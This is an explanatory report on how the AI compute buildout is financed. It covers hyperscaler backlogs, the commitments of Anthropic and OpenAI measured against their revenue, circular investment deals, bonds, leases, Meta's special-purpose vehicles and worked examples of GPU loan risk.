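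Termination rights can make a contract's headline value misleading. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to both Bloomberg and the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic is therefore committed to about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the headline value. If rents rise, SpaceX can ask for more money or find another customer. Under American accounting rules, companies generally leave revenue out of their reported backlog if the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so backlog figures are firmer than press announcements.

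Some customers, such as Oracle's, bring their own chips. The customer then bears the risk that the chips lose value, and when the contract ends, the data center's owner only has to find a new customer for the building and its power.

### The size of the backlog

The backlog figures below are from different dates. The AWS figure comes from Chen (2026), *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle gave investors their figures around the end of 2025.

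| Company | Backlog | Date | Largest customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $496bn | June 2026 | not published |
| Microsoft | $625bn | December 2025 | OpenAI, about 45% |
| Google Cloud | $240bn | December 2025 | not published |
| Oracle | $523bn | November 2025 | OpenAI, probably more than half |
| CoreWeave | $132.5bn | September 2026 | about 35% at most in late 2025 |

AWS's backlog had roughly doubled from $244 billion in six months, so the three older figures are probably out of date. Microsoft's total covers all its business customers and includes office software. Oracle's share is an estimate based on the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years.

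OpenAI also had contracts of $38 billion with AWS and $22 billion with CoreWeave in late 2025. Adding its share of Microsoft's backlog and the Oracle contract gives about $640 billion. That is close to OpenAI's own estimate of $665 billion in commitments for the end of 2025, which 龙 (2026) reports in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, citing The Information. OpenAI accounted for nearly two fifths of the combined backlog of AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, which was about $1.6 trillion at the time.

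Anthropic has since become a customer of similar size. By October 2026 it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its commitment to Google's cloud alone was about $121.3 billion by early November.

Ordinary cloud customers each promise much less, but there are so many that losing a few barely matters. If one customer accounts for 45% of the backlog, the provider could lose nearly half its backlog at once, even if that customer has only a 1% chance of failing in a year. CoreWeave used to depend even more on one customer, Microsoft, which provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, but Microsoft is one of the safest customers in the world. When a neocloud rents to Microsoft, which then serves OpenAI, Microsoft bears the risk that OpenAI can't pay.

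The labs do have many small customers of their own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, and that about 250 brought more than $10 million. But most have promised nothing. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid by usage, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic's own backlog was $10.8 billion, about 2% of the $475 billion it had promised to cloud providers, though it has been trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

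### Anthropic's ability to pay

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching charitable donations.

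Its net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but they are a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the third-quarter loss was a noncash accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic's convertible notes, debts that can turn into shares, had become more valuable.

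Estimates of Anthropic's commitments varied with what each article counted. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the figure in her title, while Kahn put the total at up to $750 billion with chip leases included. The amended filing of 10 November gave $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is 13 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter pace, but the ratio compares nearly two decades of bills with one year of sales. A fairer comparison uses the bills for a single year:

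yearly bill ÷ yearly revenue = commitments due before 2031 ÷ years until then ÷ (latest quarter's revenue × 4)

Anthropic has $451.6 billion in commitments due from October 2026 to the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. That is 1.6 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. The same calculation for OpenAI uses its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and its estimated commitments from the end of 2025.

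| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $17.0bn | $5.7bn |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6bn | $9.3bn |
| Yearly revenue at that pace | $67.8bn | $22.8bn |
| Commitments up to 2030 | $451.6bn | $665bn |
| Average yearly bill | $106bn | $133bn |
| Bill divided by revenue | 1.6 | 5.8 |

OpenAI's revenue figure is six months older than Anthropic's, so its ratio would probably be lower on current figures. A ratio above 1 means a company has to increase its sales before it can pay these bills out of them, even if it has no other costs.

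Anthropic owes less at first, $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). To hold that share, it would need about $129 billion in revenue over the year, which would require growth of about 27% every quarter. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, it owes an average of $117 billion a year. If its revenue reached $129 billion and then stopped growing, it would spend 91% of that revenue on these commitments.

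Falling prices would make this harder. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised about $93.5 billion before fees by selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026). Together these could cover its commitments for more than two years without any revenue, if it spent nothing on anything else. The risk to its suppliers therefore lies mostly in the last years of the decade.

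Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are reliable, Anthropic could pay its bills in about nine cases out of ten. But nobody has much experience forecasting revenue that grows twelve-fold in a year, and Anthropic has signed many of its commitments since then.

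### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, put the loss at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents that the Financial Times also verified. The $21 billion loss is the difference between OpenAI's revenue and the $34 billion it spent, and the rest of the larger loss probably comes mostly from accounting charges like Anthropic's.

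At the end of March 2026 OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities. It expected to use up $25 billion in 2026, including the $3.7 billion it had already used, and $57 billion in 2027. On those forecasts it would use up about $78 billion more by the end of 2027, so it would have to raise more money by around then.

OpenAI's plans also change a lot. It gave investors a target of $600 billion for computing in February and $856 billion in July, while its projected cash burn improved to $278 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The February target was lower than the $665 billion OpenAI had estimated for its commitments two months earlier. These two figures may cover different costs or years. If they don't, OpenAI must have expected to cancel, postpone or renegotiate some of its contracts, which would make its suppliers'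 backlogs less certain.

### Circular deals

Some of the money the labs have promised to spend comes from the companies that will receive it. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's Azure. Zinner found that several of Anthropic's suppliers were also its shareholders or lenders.

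Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, and it records a stake in the lab worth $10 billion. Its cash has fallen by only the $3 billion it paid to make the chips.

If the lab attracts paying users, it can buy its next chips with its own money. In that case the demand was real, and the investment let the lab buy chips earlier. If no users come, the chip maker has to write off its stake. Over the whole period it has lost $3 billion making chips that no outsider paid for. But its first year looked like a boom, and other companies may have built data centres in response.

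An outsider can tell the two cases apart by comparing what a lab spends on computing with what it earns from customers who have no stake in it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so it needed investors' money to pay its suppliers. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on computing. By Kahn's separate figures, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, the share would be closer to three quarters. Either way, sales covered the bill, so Anthropic is so far an example of investment that brought real demand forward.

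OpenAI's customers pay for the capacity that serves them, but much of its demand for training capacity will last only as long as investors keep funding it. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue. Its cost of revenue, mainly for running its models for customers, was $3.5 billion. It spent another $8.6 billion on research and development, including training.

The terms of the investment also matter. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This funding would stop if customers didn't appear, so it couldn't mask a lack of them for long. But Anthropic would then lose the money just when it was struggling to pay for its capacity.

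Loans from suppliers can hide weak demand for much longer. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, is providing $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Until then, the owner of the chips would receive its rent on time, whether or not Anthropic's customers were paying for the capacity.

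Nvidia went further with CoreWeave. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, until April 2032, the capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. While chips are scarce, this agreement costs Nvidia very little. In a glut, CoreWeave would report revenue from its own chip supplier for machines that no other customer wanted.

Circular deals also affect profits outside the cloud business. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Such gains raise Amazon's net income but would reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

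### When the contract ends before the chip does

Many contracts are shorter than the six years over which owners depreciate their chips. Suppose the reference chip's owner signs a three-year contract at $1.70 an hour for every hour of the year. By the end of the contract, the owner has earned $33,900 and needs only another $6,100 to recover the chip's price, but the chip is still on the books at $20,000.

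If the chip then rents for $1.35, about the rate for an A100 in October 2026, with a 70% paid share, it earns about $4,800 a year. The owner recovers the rest of the price in 15 months, but still reports a loss of about $1,850 in each of the last three years because depreciation is $6,667 a year. If nobody wants the chip, the owner has to write off the whole $20,000, even though it has only $6,100 of the price left to recover in cash.

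Renewals have gone well so far. CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that a customer renting more than 10,000 H100s had renewed early, at a price within 5% of the original. CoreWeave's three-year renewal for A100s runs to 2029, nine years after Nvidia introduced the chip. An A100 that CoreWeave installed in 2022 would be fully depreciated in 2028, so the company would record no depreciation on it in the last year of the renewal.

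But CoreWeave chooses which renewals to publicise, and the A100 renewal came during a shortage. The much larger contracts that AI labs signed in 2025 and 2026 will mostly end around 2030 and 2031. The owners of the chips will then be trying to renew at about the same time, with far more capacity to rent out.

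## Where does the money for AI capacity come from?

An AI lab pays for computing over several years, but the company that supplies it has to buy the chips and the building first. When Amazon, Microsoft and Google built their clouds, their older businesses supplied most of the money. AI capacity now costs more than these companies' operations bring in, so they are also borrowing, selling shares and renting capacity.

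### Cash from operations

Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came after June, when the twelve-month figure was still $150.6 billion. In the third quarter, three of the four companies spent more than they took in. The Amazon figures come from Moltzen (2026), *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*.

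| Third quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 77.3 | −34.9 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Some of Alphabet's shortfall is temporary, as the company attributed part of it to a European Commission fine and the cost of building up stocks of TPU systems for sale. Amazon's shortfall is much larger, and its operations covered only 55% of its capital expenditure.

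In December 2025, Sung Cho of Goldman Sachs said that hyperscalers had so far funded 90% of AI capital expenditure from operating cash and 10% from corporate debt, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* In 2026, however, the combined capital expenditure of the four hyperscalers and Oracle will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

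EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives quarterly averages from a study by Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis economists of how large data centre builders got their money in the seven quarters to mid-2026. Operations brought in $197.5 billion and new borrowing, after repayments, $30.2 billion. The builders invested $196.4 billion, paid shareholders about $27 billion in dividends and share buybacks, and added about $4 billion to cash reserves. They could therefore have paid for nearly all their investment without new debt if they had stopped paying shareholders. By the third quarter, this was no longer true of Amazon.

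In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. He manages bonds at Invesco, an investment firm that may hold these companies' debt. His forecast depends on capital expenditure growing more slowly after 2027, which would also reduce the companies' need to borrow.

### Bonds

A corporate bond is a loan that a company divides into pieces and sells to investors such as pension funds and insurers. The company usually pays fixed interest and returns the full sum on a set date. Buyers have a claim on the company's entire income, so if Amazon sells a bond to build a data centre and the data centre fails, Amazon still has to repay the bond from the income of its shops and ordinary cloud business.

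Hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In 2026 they sold about three times as much. Brill gives these amounts:

| Company | Dollar bonds in 2026 ($bn) | Bonds in other currencies ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | about 36 |
| Alphabet | 45 | about 35 |
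| Meta | 25 | – |
| Oracle | 25 | – |

Brill also writes that Microsoft had sold none, but it announced a $25 billion sale at the end of October. Moltzen, citing the companies' filings, reports that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. Brill's figures probably stop just before that week.

They add up to $229 billion, and the week's borrowing, with the euros worth about $17 billion, brings the total to about $296 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies, which may be the totals before and after that week. Alphabet then borrowed 6 billion Canadian dollars on 19 November, bringing the total to about $300 billion. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026),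 the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in the year, about 8% of all bond sales by investment-grade companies (those rated unlikely to default).

This is far more than the companies needed to cover their capital expenditure in 2026, when the four largest still had positive free cash flow over twelve months. Part of the money replaces old debt or goes to shareholders, and Microsoft listed both among the possible uses of its $25 billion. Part of it is probably for 2027, when the companies expect to spend more.

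Borrowing costs differ a lot between companies. On bonds due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15%, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%, so Oracle pays $250 million a year more than Microsoft on every $10 billion borrowed. These companies' bonds due in 2027 carry rates between 0.8% and 4.55%.

### Bank credit and equipment finance

With a revolving credit line, banks agree to lend a company up to a limit, and the company borrows and repays as it likes. At the end of September Amazon had two such lines with a combined limit of $20 billion, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). That amount would cover less than two months of a shortfall like the third quarter's, so the lines are mainly a reserve.

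Amazon has also arranged up to about $80 billion of finance for equipment deliveries, which it can use from the first quarter of 2027 to the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's filing ties the finance to equipment orders, and the amount depends on their size, timing and price, although ServerNews calls this a credit line too. Spread evenly over the seven quarters, the full $80 billion would provide about $11 billion a quarter, or 15% of what Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026.

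A smaller company, such as a data centre developer, may take a short-term bridge loan from a bank to start building, then replace it with longer-term debt once it has tenants. Moltzen's site reports a $1.125 billion bridge loan to Core Scientific, a data centre operator.

### New shares

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money or pay interest on it, but each existing shareholder then owns a smaller part of the company. Oracle, which pays the most to borrow through bonds, has relied heavily on selling shares. ServerNews reports that it completed a $20 billion share sale in 2026, then announced another $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes. These add up to the $40 billion that Oracle had said it would raise in its 2027 financial year.

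AI labs depend on shareholders much more than cloud providers do, because they have no older business to draw on. Anthropic's November listing raised nearly as much as Amazon raised from bonds that year, and much of the proceeds of the listing will go to cloud providers to rent computing capacity.

### Leases

A hyperscaler can also leave the borrowing to a developer, who takes out a loan to build a data centre and repays it with rent from the hyperscaler's long lease. Lenders accept a little-known developer because they are relying on the hyperscaler's rent. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's view that this arrangement lets strong companies support weaker borrowers with no immediate, direct effect on their own balance sheets.

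Until a data centre opens, the tenant normally mentions the lease only in a note to its accounts, which gives the total future rent. When the lease starts, the tenant records a liability for what that rent is worth today. For a 16-year lease at $100 million a year, the note would show $1.6 billion, but the liability would be only about $980 million at a 6.5% discount rate. Companies usually report operating lease liabilities separately from debt.

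*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not started at mid-2026. Alphabet reported $152 billion of such leases and other obligations at the end of September.

Developers can sell bonds backed by the rent from several data centres, a practice called securitisation. Vantage Data Centers raised $1.125 billion in the first such sale in 2018, and 27 deals raised $13.3 billion in 2025, according to World Finance. Investors can buy the safer slices, which get paid first, or accept more risk for more interest. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier debt from data centre deals.

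### Special-purpose vehicles

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow against it. In the usual arrangement, according to BIS, outside investors provide most of the vehicle's equity, the hyperscaler takes a minority stake, and the vehicle borrows the rest of the money privately. The vehicle then builds a data centre, rents it to the hyperscaler, and uses the rent to pay its lenders. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler owes something much like debt, but most of it does not appear on its balance sheet.

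#### Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build a data centre campus called Hyperion. Meta owns 20% of the venture and the funds own 80%. The outside money came through a vehicle named Beignet Investor, which raised $30 billion. World Finance, citing the Financial Times, says private credit funds lent $27 billion of this and Blue Owl put in $3 billion of equity.

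The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling systems, while Meta buys the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus. On that estimate, Meta would pay roughly twice as much for Hyperion's equipment as the venture pays for the rest, so most of the cost would still appear in Meta's own accounts.

Meta has leased the whole campus for four years, with rent starting in 2029 and options to extend. Four years of rent will not repay a loan on a campus built to last for decades, which is a problem for lenders. If the vehicle owed $27 billion when the campus opened, at an assumed interest rate of 6.5%, and repaid it in equal annual payments over 20 years, each payment would be about $2.45 billion. It would still owe about $24 billion after four years, when Meta could leave.

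Meta solved this with a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference in cash, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount after four years equaled the $24 billion still owed and the campus was worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $9 billion. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

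The next table uses the same assumed loan and rent to show what would appear in Meta's accounts. The $28 billion is Cape Fear Advisors' count of the total cap on Meta's guarantees at mid-2026, and probably all or nearly all of it is for Hyperion.

| Item | Amount | Treatment in Meta's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's loan | $27bn | Not Meta's debt |
| Meta's 20% stake | – | An investment |
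| Rent for the first four years | $9.8bn | In a note until 2029, then a liability of about $8.4bn |
| Rent for the next 16 years | $39bn | No liability unless renewal is reasonably certain |
| Guarantee | up to $28bn | In a note, with a liability only if payment becomes probable |

If Meta had borrowed the $27 billion itself, all of it would have counted as debt from the start. Under American accounting rules, a company generally puts a vehicle's debt on its own balance sheet only if it controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle's results and has a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta treats the venture as one it does not control. It also considers a payment under the guarantee not probable, so it has recorded no liability for one.

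The short lease lets Meta leave the campus in 2033 without paying much if other companies want it. If AI demand has collapsed, few companies will want a huge campus in rural Louisiana, and leaving could cost Meta billions. In a weak market, the lease is therefore close to ordinary debt, at least for 16 years.

#### The El Paso campus

Meta arranged a similar deal with BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso, Texas, and published more of the numbers. Meta contributes land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock contributes about $4.9 billion in cash. The venture then pays Meta about $1 billion, which leaves Meta with $1.3 billion of the remaining $6.2 billion, or roughly 20%. Rent begins in 2028.

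BlackRock is paying part of its share with money from a $12.5 billion debt issue. The leases again run for four years, with four options that could extend them to 20. Meta's guarantees have a threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time. Since the threshold starts slightly above the debt, lenders appear protected on nearly all of it if Meta leaves early.

### Loans against chips

A neocloud can borrow against the chips it buys. The lender gets a claim on the chips and, because chips lose value quickly, often on the customer's payments too. If a lender advances $30,000 on the reference chip and the owner repays $6,000 a year, the owner still owes $12,000 after three years. If the owner then goes bankrupt and the chip sells for $8,000, the lender loses $4,000 unless a customer's contract covers it.

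Chip makers sometimes take on that loss. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that they can guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, which helps weaker companies borrow to buy them. In the example, a guarantee of $12,000 would cost the chip maker $4,000. The chip maker gets a sale now but risks a loss later, when its new chips may also be hard to sell.

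Nvidia has also guaranteed rent. In August 2026 it agreed to cover up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a developer, is building for OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia would pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay rent. The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts and shrinks over 20 years.

Owners can also raise money by selling chips they already have to investors, then paying rent to keep using them. ServerNews reports that Amazon planned to do this with $8 billion of AI chips.

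### Official totals

Estimates of the borrowing and promises behind AI range from hundreds of billions of dollars to several trillion.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed market estimate | $599bn | AI-related debt issued in 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | over $680bn | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October |
| Federal Reserve | over $1.1tn | Public debt for advanced computing that borrowers still owe |
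| Federal Reserve | over $1tn | Leases yet to begin at seven companies |
| Federal Reserve | over $2tn | Guarantees and contract commitments at the same companies |
| Federal Reserve | close to $1tn | Exposure of the largest US banks |
| Bank of England | just over $4tn | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities at six companies |

The first two amounts measure nearly the same thing in different ways. The Fed counted public bonds and Rule 144A securities, which large institutions may buy and trade among themselves. It left out private placements made directly to investors under Section 4(a)(2) of American securities law, so the true amount of new debt is probably higher than the Fed's figure. EconoTimes warns against treating either estimate as part of the other. It does not say who produced the $599 billion estimate or fully define it, so the Fed's figure is the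 better one to use.

Most of the new debt companies took on in 2026 is also included in their $1.1 trillion of outstanding debt, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

The $3 trillion of leases and commitments is mostly future obligations, not money that anyone has raised. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings, at dates close to the end of June, and got $3.18 trillion: $1.93 trillion of contracts with suppliers, $1.14 trillion of leases that hadn't begun and $115 billion of guarantees. The largest group of purchase contracts was Alphabet's $707 billion, which includes energy and online content as well as supplies for data centres. Guarantees for other companies were about 4% of the total, or 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came after the Fed's mid-2026 cut-off.

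Companies may borrow to pay for purchases they have already committed to, so adding commitments to debt can count the same money more than once. Suppose a company orders $10 billion of chips in June and pays for them in October by selling a $10 billion bond to a bank. The $10 billion would count as a purchase commitment in June, as new debt in October, as outstanding debt after that, and as part of the bank's exposure. Adding all four figures would give $40 billion for one $10 billion purchase.

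Hyperion's obligations overlap between companies in the same way. The financing vehicle owes its lenders, Meta owes the vehicle rent, and Meta has guaranteed the value of the campus. The rent is meant to repay the loan, and the guarantee matters if the rent stops early. Meta's maximum exposure includes both the rent and the guarantee, since it could owe some of each, but adding the loan would count the cost of the buildings again.

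The amounts are also not all equally likely to fall due. A company must repay a bond in full, but it may never have to pay anything on a guarantee. Lichtenberg notes that the Fed did not discount the leases and commitments to present value, and that it described them as not directly comparable with debt.

The Bank of England's $4 trillion figure includes debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), so it probably includes most of the Fed's $3 trillion. The Fed's seven companies had close to $800 billion of their own debt. Adding that to their $3.18 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees gives about $4 trillion, though the near match is partly luck because the two figures cover different companies. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the Bank's six companies as Alphabet,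 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Fed's seven include Broadcom and Nvidia but not SpaceX.

The totals also leave out some obligations. The $3 trillion covers only what the seven large companies have promised, not the debts of developers or the commitments of AI labs. At the Ohio campus, for example, it excludes OpenAI's rent, SB Energy's building costs and the power plants. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Nobody has published a total that traces each dollar from the lender to the chip or building it paid for.

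## How does borrowing change the risk?

A loan gives the lender the first claim on the cash an AI chip earns and sets dates by which the owner has to pay, but it doesn't change how much the chip earns. Amazon and Microsoft built their clouds with very little long-term debt, so a bad year lowered their profit and did little other harm. A neocloud that borrows to buy most of its chips can default in a similar year.

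### The reference chip with a loan

Suppose the reference chip's owner puts in $8,000 of its own money, borrows the other $32,000 at 10%, and agrees to repay it in five equal yearly payments. Each payment covers that year's interest and part of the loan:

yearly payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)⁻⁵) = $32,000 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) = about $8,441

Interest adds about $10,200 over the five years. Lenders judge such a loan by its debt service cover. This is the cash an asset earns divided by the interest and repayments due in the same period. If the ratio is below 1, the owner has to find money elsewhere.

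| Rent and paid share | Yearly cash | Debt service cover | Six-year gain if bought with cash | Six-year gain with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35, 70% | $10,950 | 1.30 | $25,700 | $15,500 |
| $2.35, 55% | $7,930 | 0.94 | $7,600 | −$2,600 |
| $1.70, 70% | $6,960 | 0.82 | $1,800 | −$8,400 |

The last column assumes that the owner covers any shortfall from other income. At $1.70 an hour, an owner that paid cash gets its $40,000 back plus a poor return of about 1% a year, and no lender can take the chip. An owner that borrowed is $1,480 short every year, or $14.8 million for 10,000 chips. If it can't find that money elsewhere, it defaults, even though the chip would have earned back its purchase price.

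With the loan, the owner needs a rent of at least $1.94 at a 70% paid share, or a paid share of at least 58% at a rent of $2.35. Without the loan, a rent of $1.65 at a 70% paid share, or a paid share of 49% at a rent of $2.35, would return the purchase price over six years.

Owners accept this because debt raises their return when things go well. At a constant $2.35, the chip earns about 16% a year and the lender takes only 10% on its share, so the owner earns about 32% a year on its $8,000. Borrowing also lets a small company grow faster. With $40 million of its own, it can buy 5,000 chips instead of 1,000.

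The rents of the past few years would at times have made this loan hard to repay. For a chip bought in spring 2023 and rented on one-year contracts at the middle of SemiAnalysis's range, the cover would have been 1.8 in the first year, 1.3 in the second, 1.0 in the third and 1.3 in the fourth. In the third year, the owner would have had less than $100 per chip left after paying the lender. An owner that renewed at $1.70 in October 2025 would have fallen short of its loan payments for the next twelve months, even though new contracts were back at $2.35 by March. An owner without debt could have waited for rents to recover.

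### Long debts on short-lived chips

Slower repayment would have let the borrower make that year's payments. Repaying the $32,000 over ten years instead of five cuts the yearly payment to about $5,210 and raises the cover at $1.70 to 1.34. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 15% has a smaller effect, increasing the yearly payment on the five-year loan only to about $9,550.

But the chip will not last ten years in most data centres, and its resale value falls much faster than the debt. The next table assumes that the value drops by about 26% a year, which leaves 16% of its original price after six years, the same share as for the smaller A100 on eBay.

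| End of year | Resale value | Owed on five-year loan | Owed on ten-year loan | Owed on a bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29,500 | $26,800 | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| 2 | $21,700 | $21,000 | $27,800 | $32,000 |
| 3 | $16,000 | $14,700 | $25,400 | $32,000 |
| 4 | $11,800 | $7,700 | $22,700 | $32,000 |
| 5 | $8,700 | $0 | $19,700 | $32,000 |
| 6 | $6,400 | $0 | $16,500 | $32,000 |

The lender could always recover its money on the five-year loan by selling the chip, though only barely in the second year, whereas it never could on the ten-year loan.

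Lenders to neoclouds therefore usually want the loan repaid before the customer's contract ends, so the length of the contract largely determines how much a neocloud can borrow. With a five-year take-or-pay contract at $1.70 for every hour, the chip earns $11,300 a year and the five-year loan has a cover of 1.34. If the contract lasts only three years, the owner still owes $14,700 when it expires, and repayment depends on someone else renting a three-year-old chip at a good price. A cautious lender would insist on repayment within three years. To keep the cover at 1.3, it could then lend only about $21,600, or 54% of the chip's price.

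If the $32,000 is a bond, the owner pays only $3,200 of interest a year at 10%, which the chip covers more than twice over even at $1.70. The danger comes when the bond is due, because an owner that saved every dollar left after interest for six years would have about $22,600, or $9,400 less than it owes. Growing companies rarely save that money. They buy more chips and plan to repay the old bond by selling a new one, which works only if investors are still willing to buy.

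Hyperscalers have issued bonds that last much longer than their chips. A company that issues a bond due in 2046 has to replace its chips about three times before the bond matures. Bond buyers accept this from Microsoft because its office software and ordinary cloud business will still be earning money when the chips are gone. They would be unwise to lend for that long to a company with no other income.

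### Collateral and guarantees

Lenders take a claim on the chips so they can recover their money if the owner stops paying. But a chip's price depends on what buyers expect to earn from it, so a fall in rents that causes a default also lowers the value of the collateral.

Suppose rents start at $2.35 and fall by 18% a year. The cover on the five-year loan is 1.3 in the first year, just under 1 in the second and 0.74 in the third, so the owner probably defaults in the third year. The owner still owes $21,000 at the start of that year. The chip will bring in about $15,700 over its remaining four years, and a buyer that wants a 10% return would pay only about $13,000 for it. The lender loses $8,000, and the owner loses its own $8,000. The price could be even lower, because other lenders would be selling the same model at the same time.

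Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, note in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that investors already doubt the long-term value of the data centres behind some large loans. But in 2026 the shortage of chips helped lenders. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that even the company's older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). High rents also support the chips' resale value, but rents can fall before the loans are repaid.

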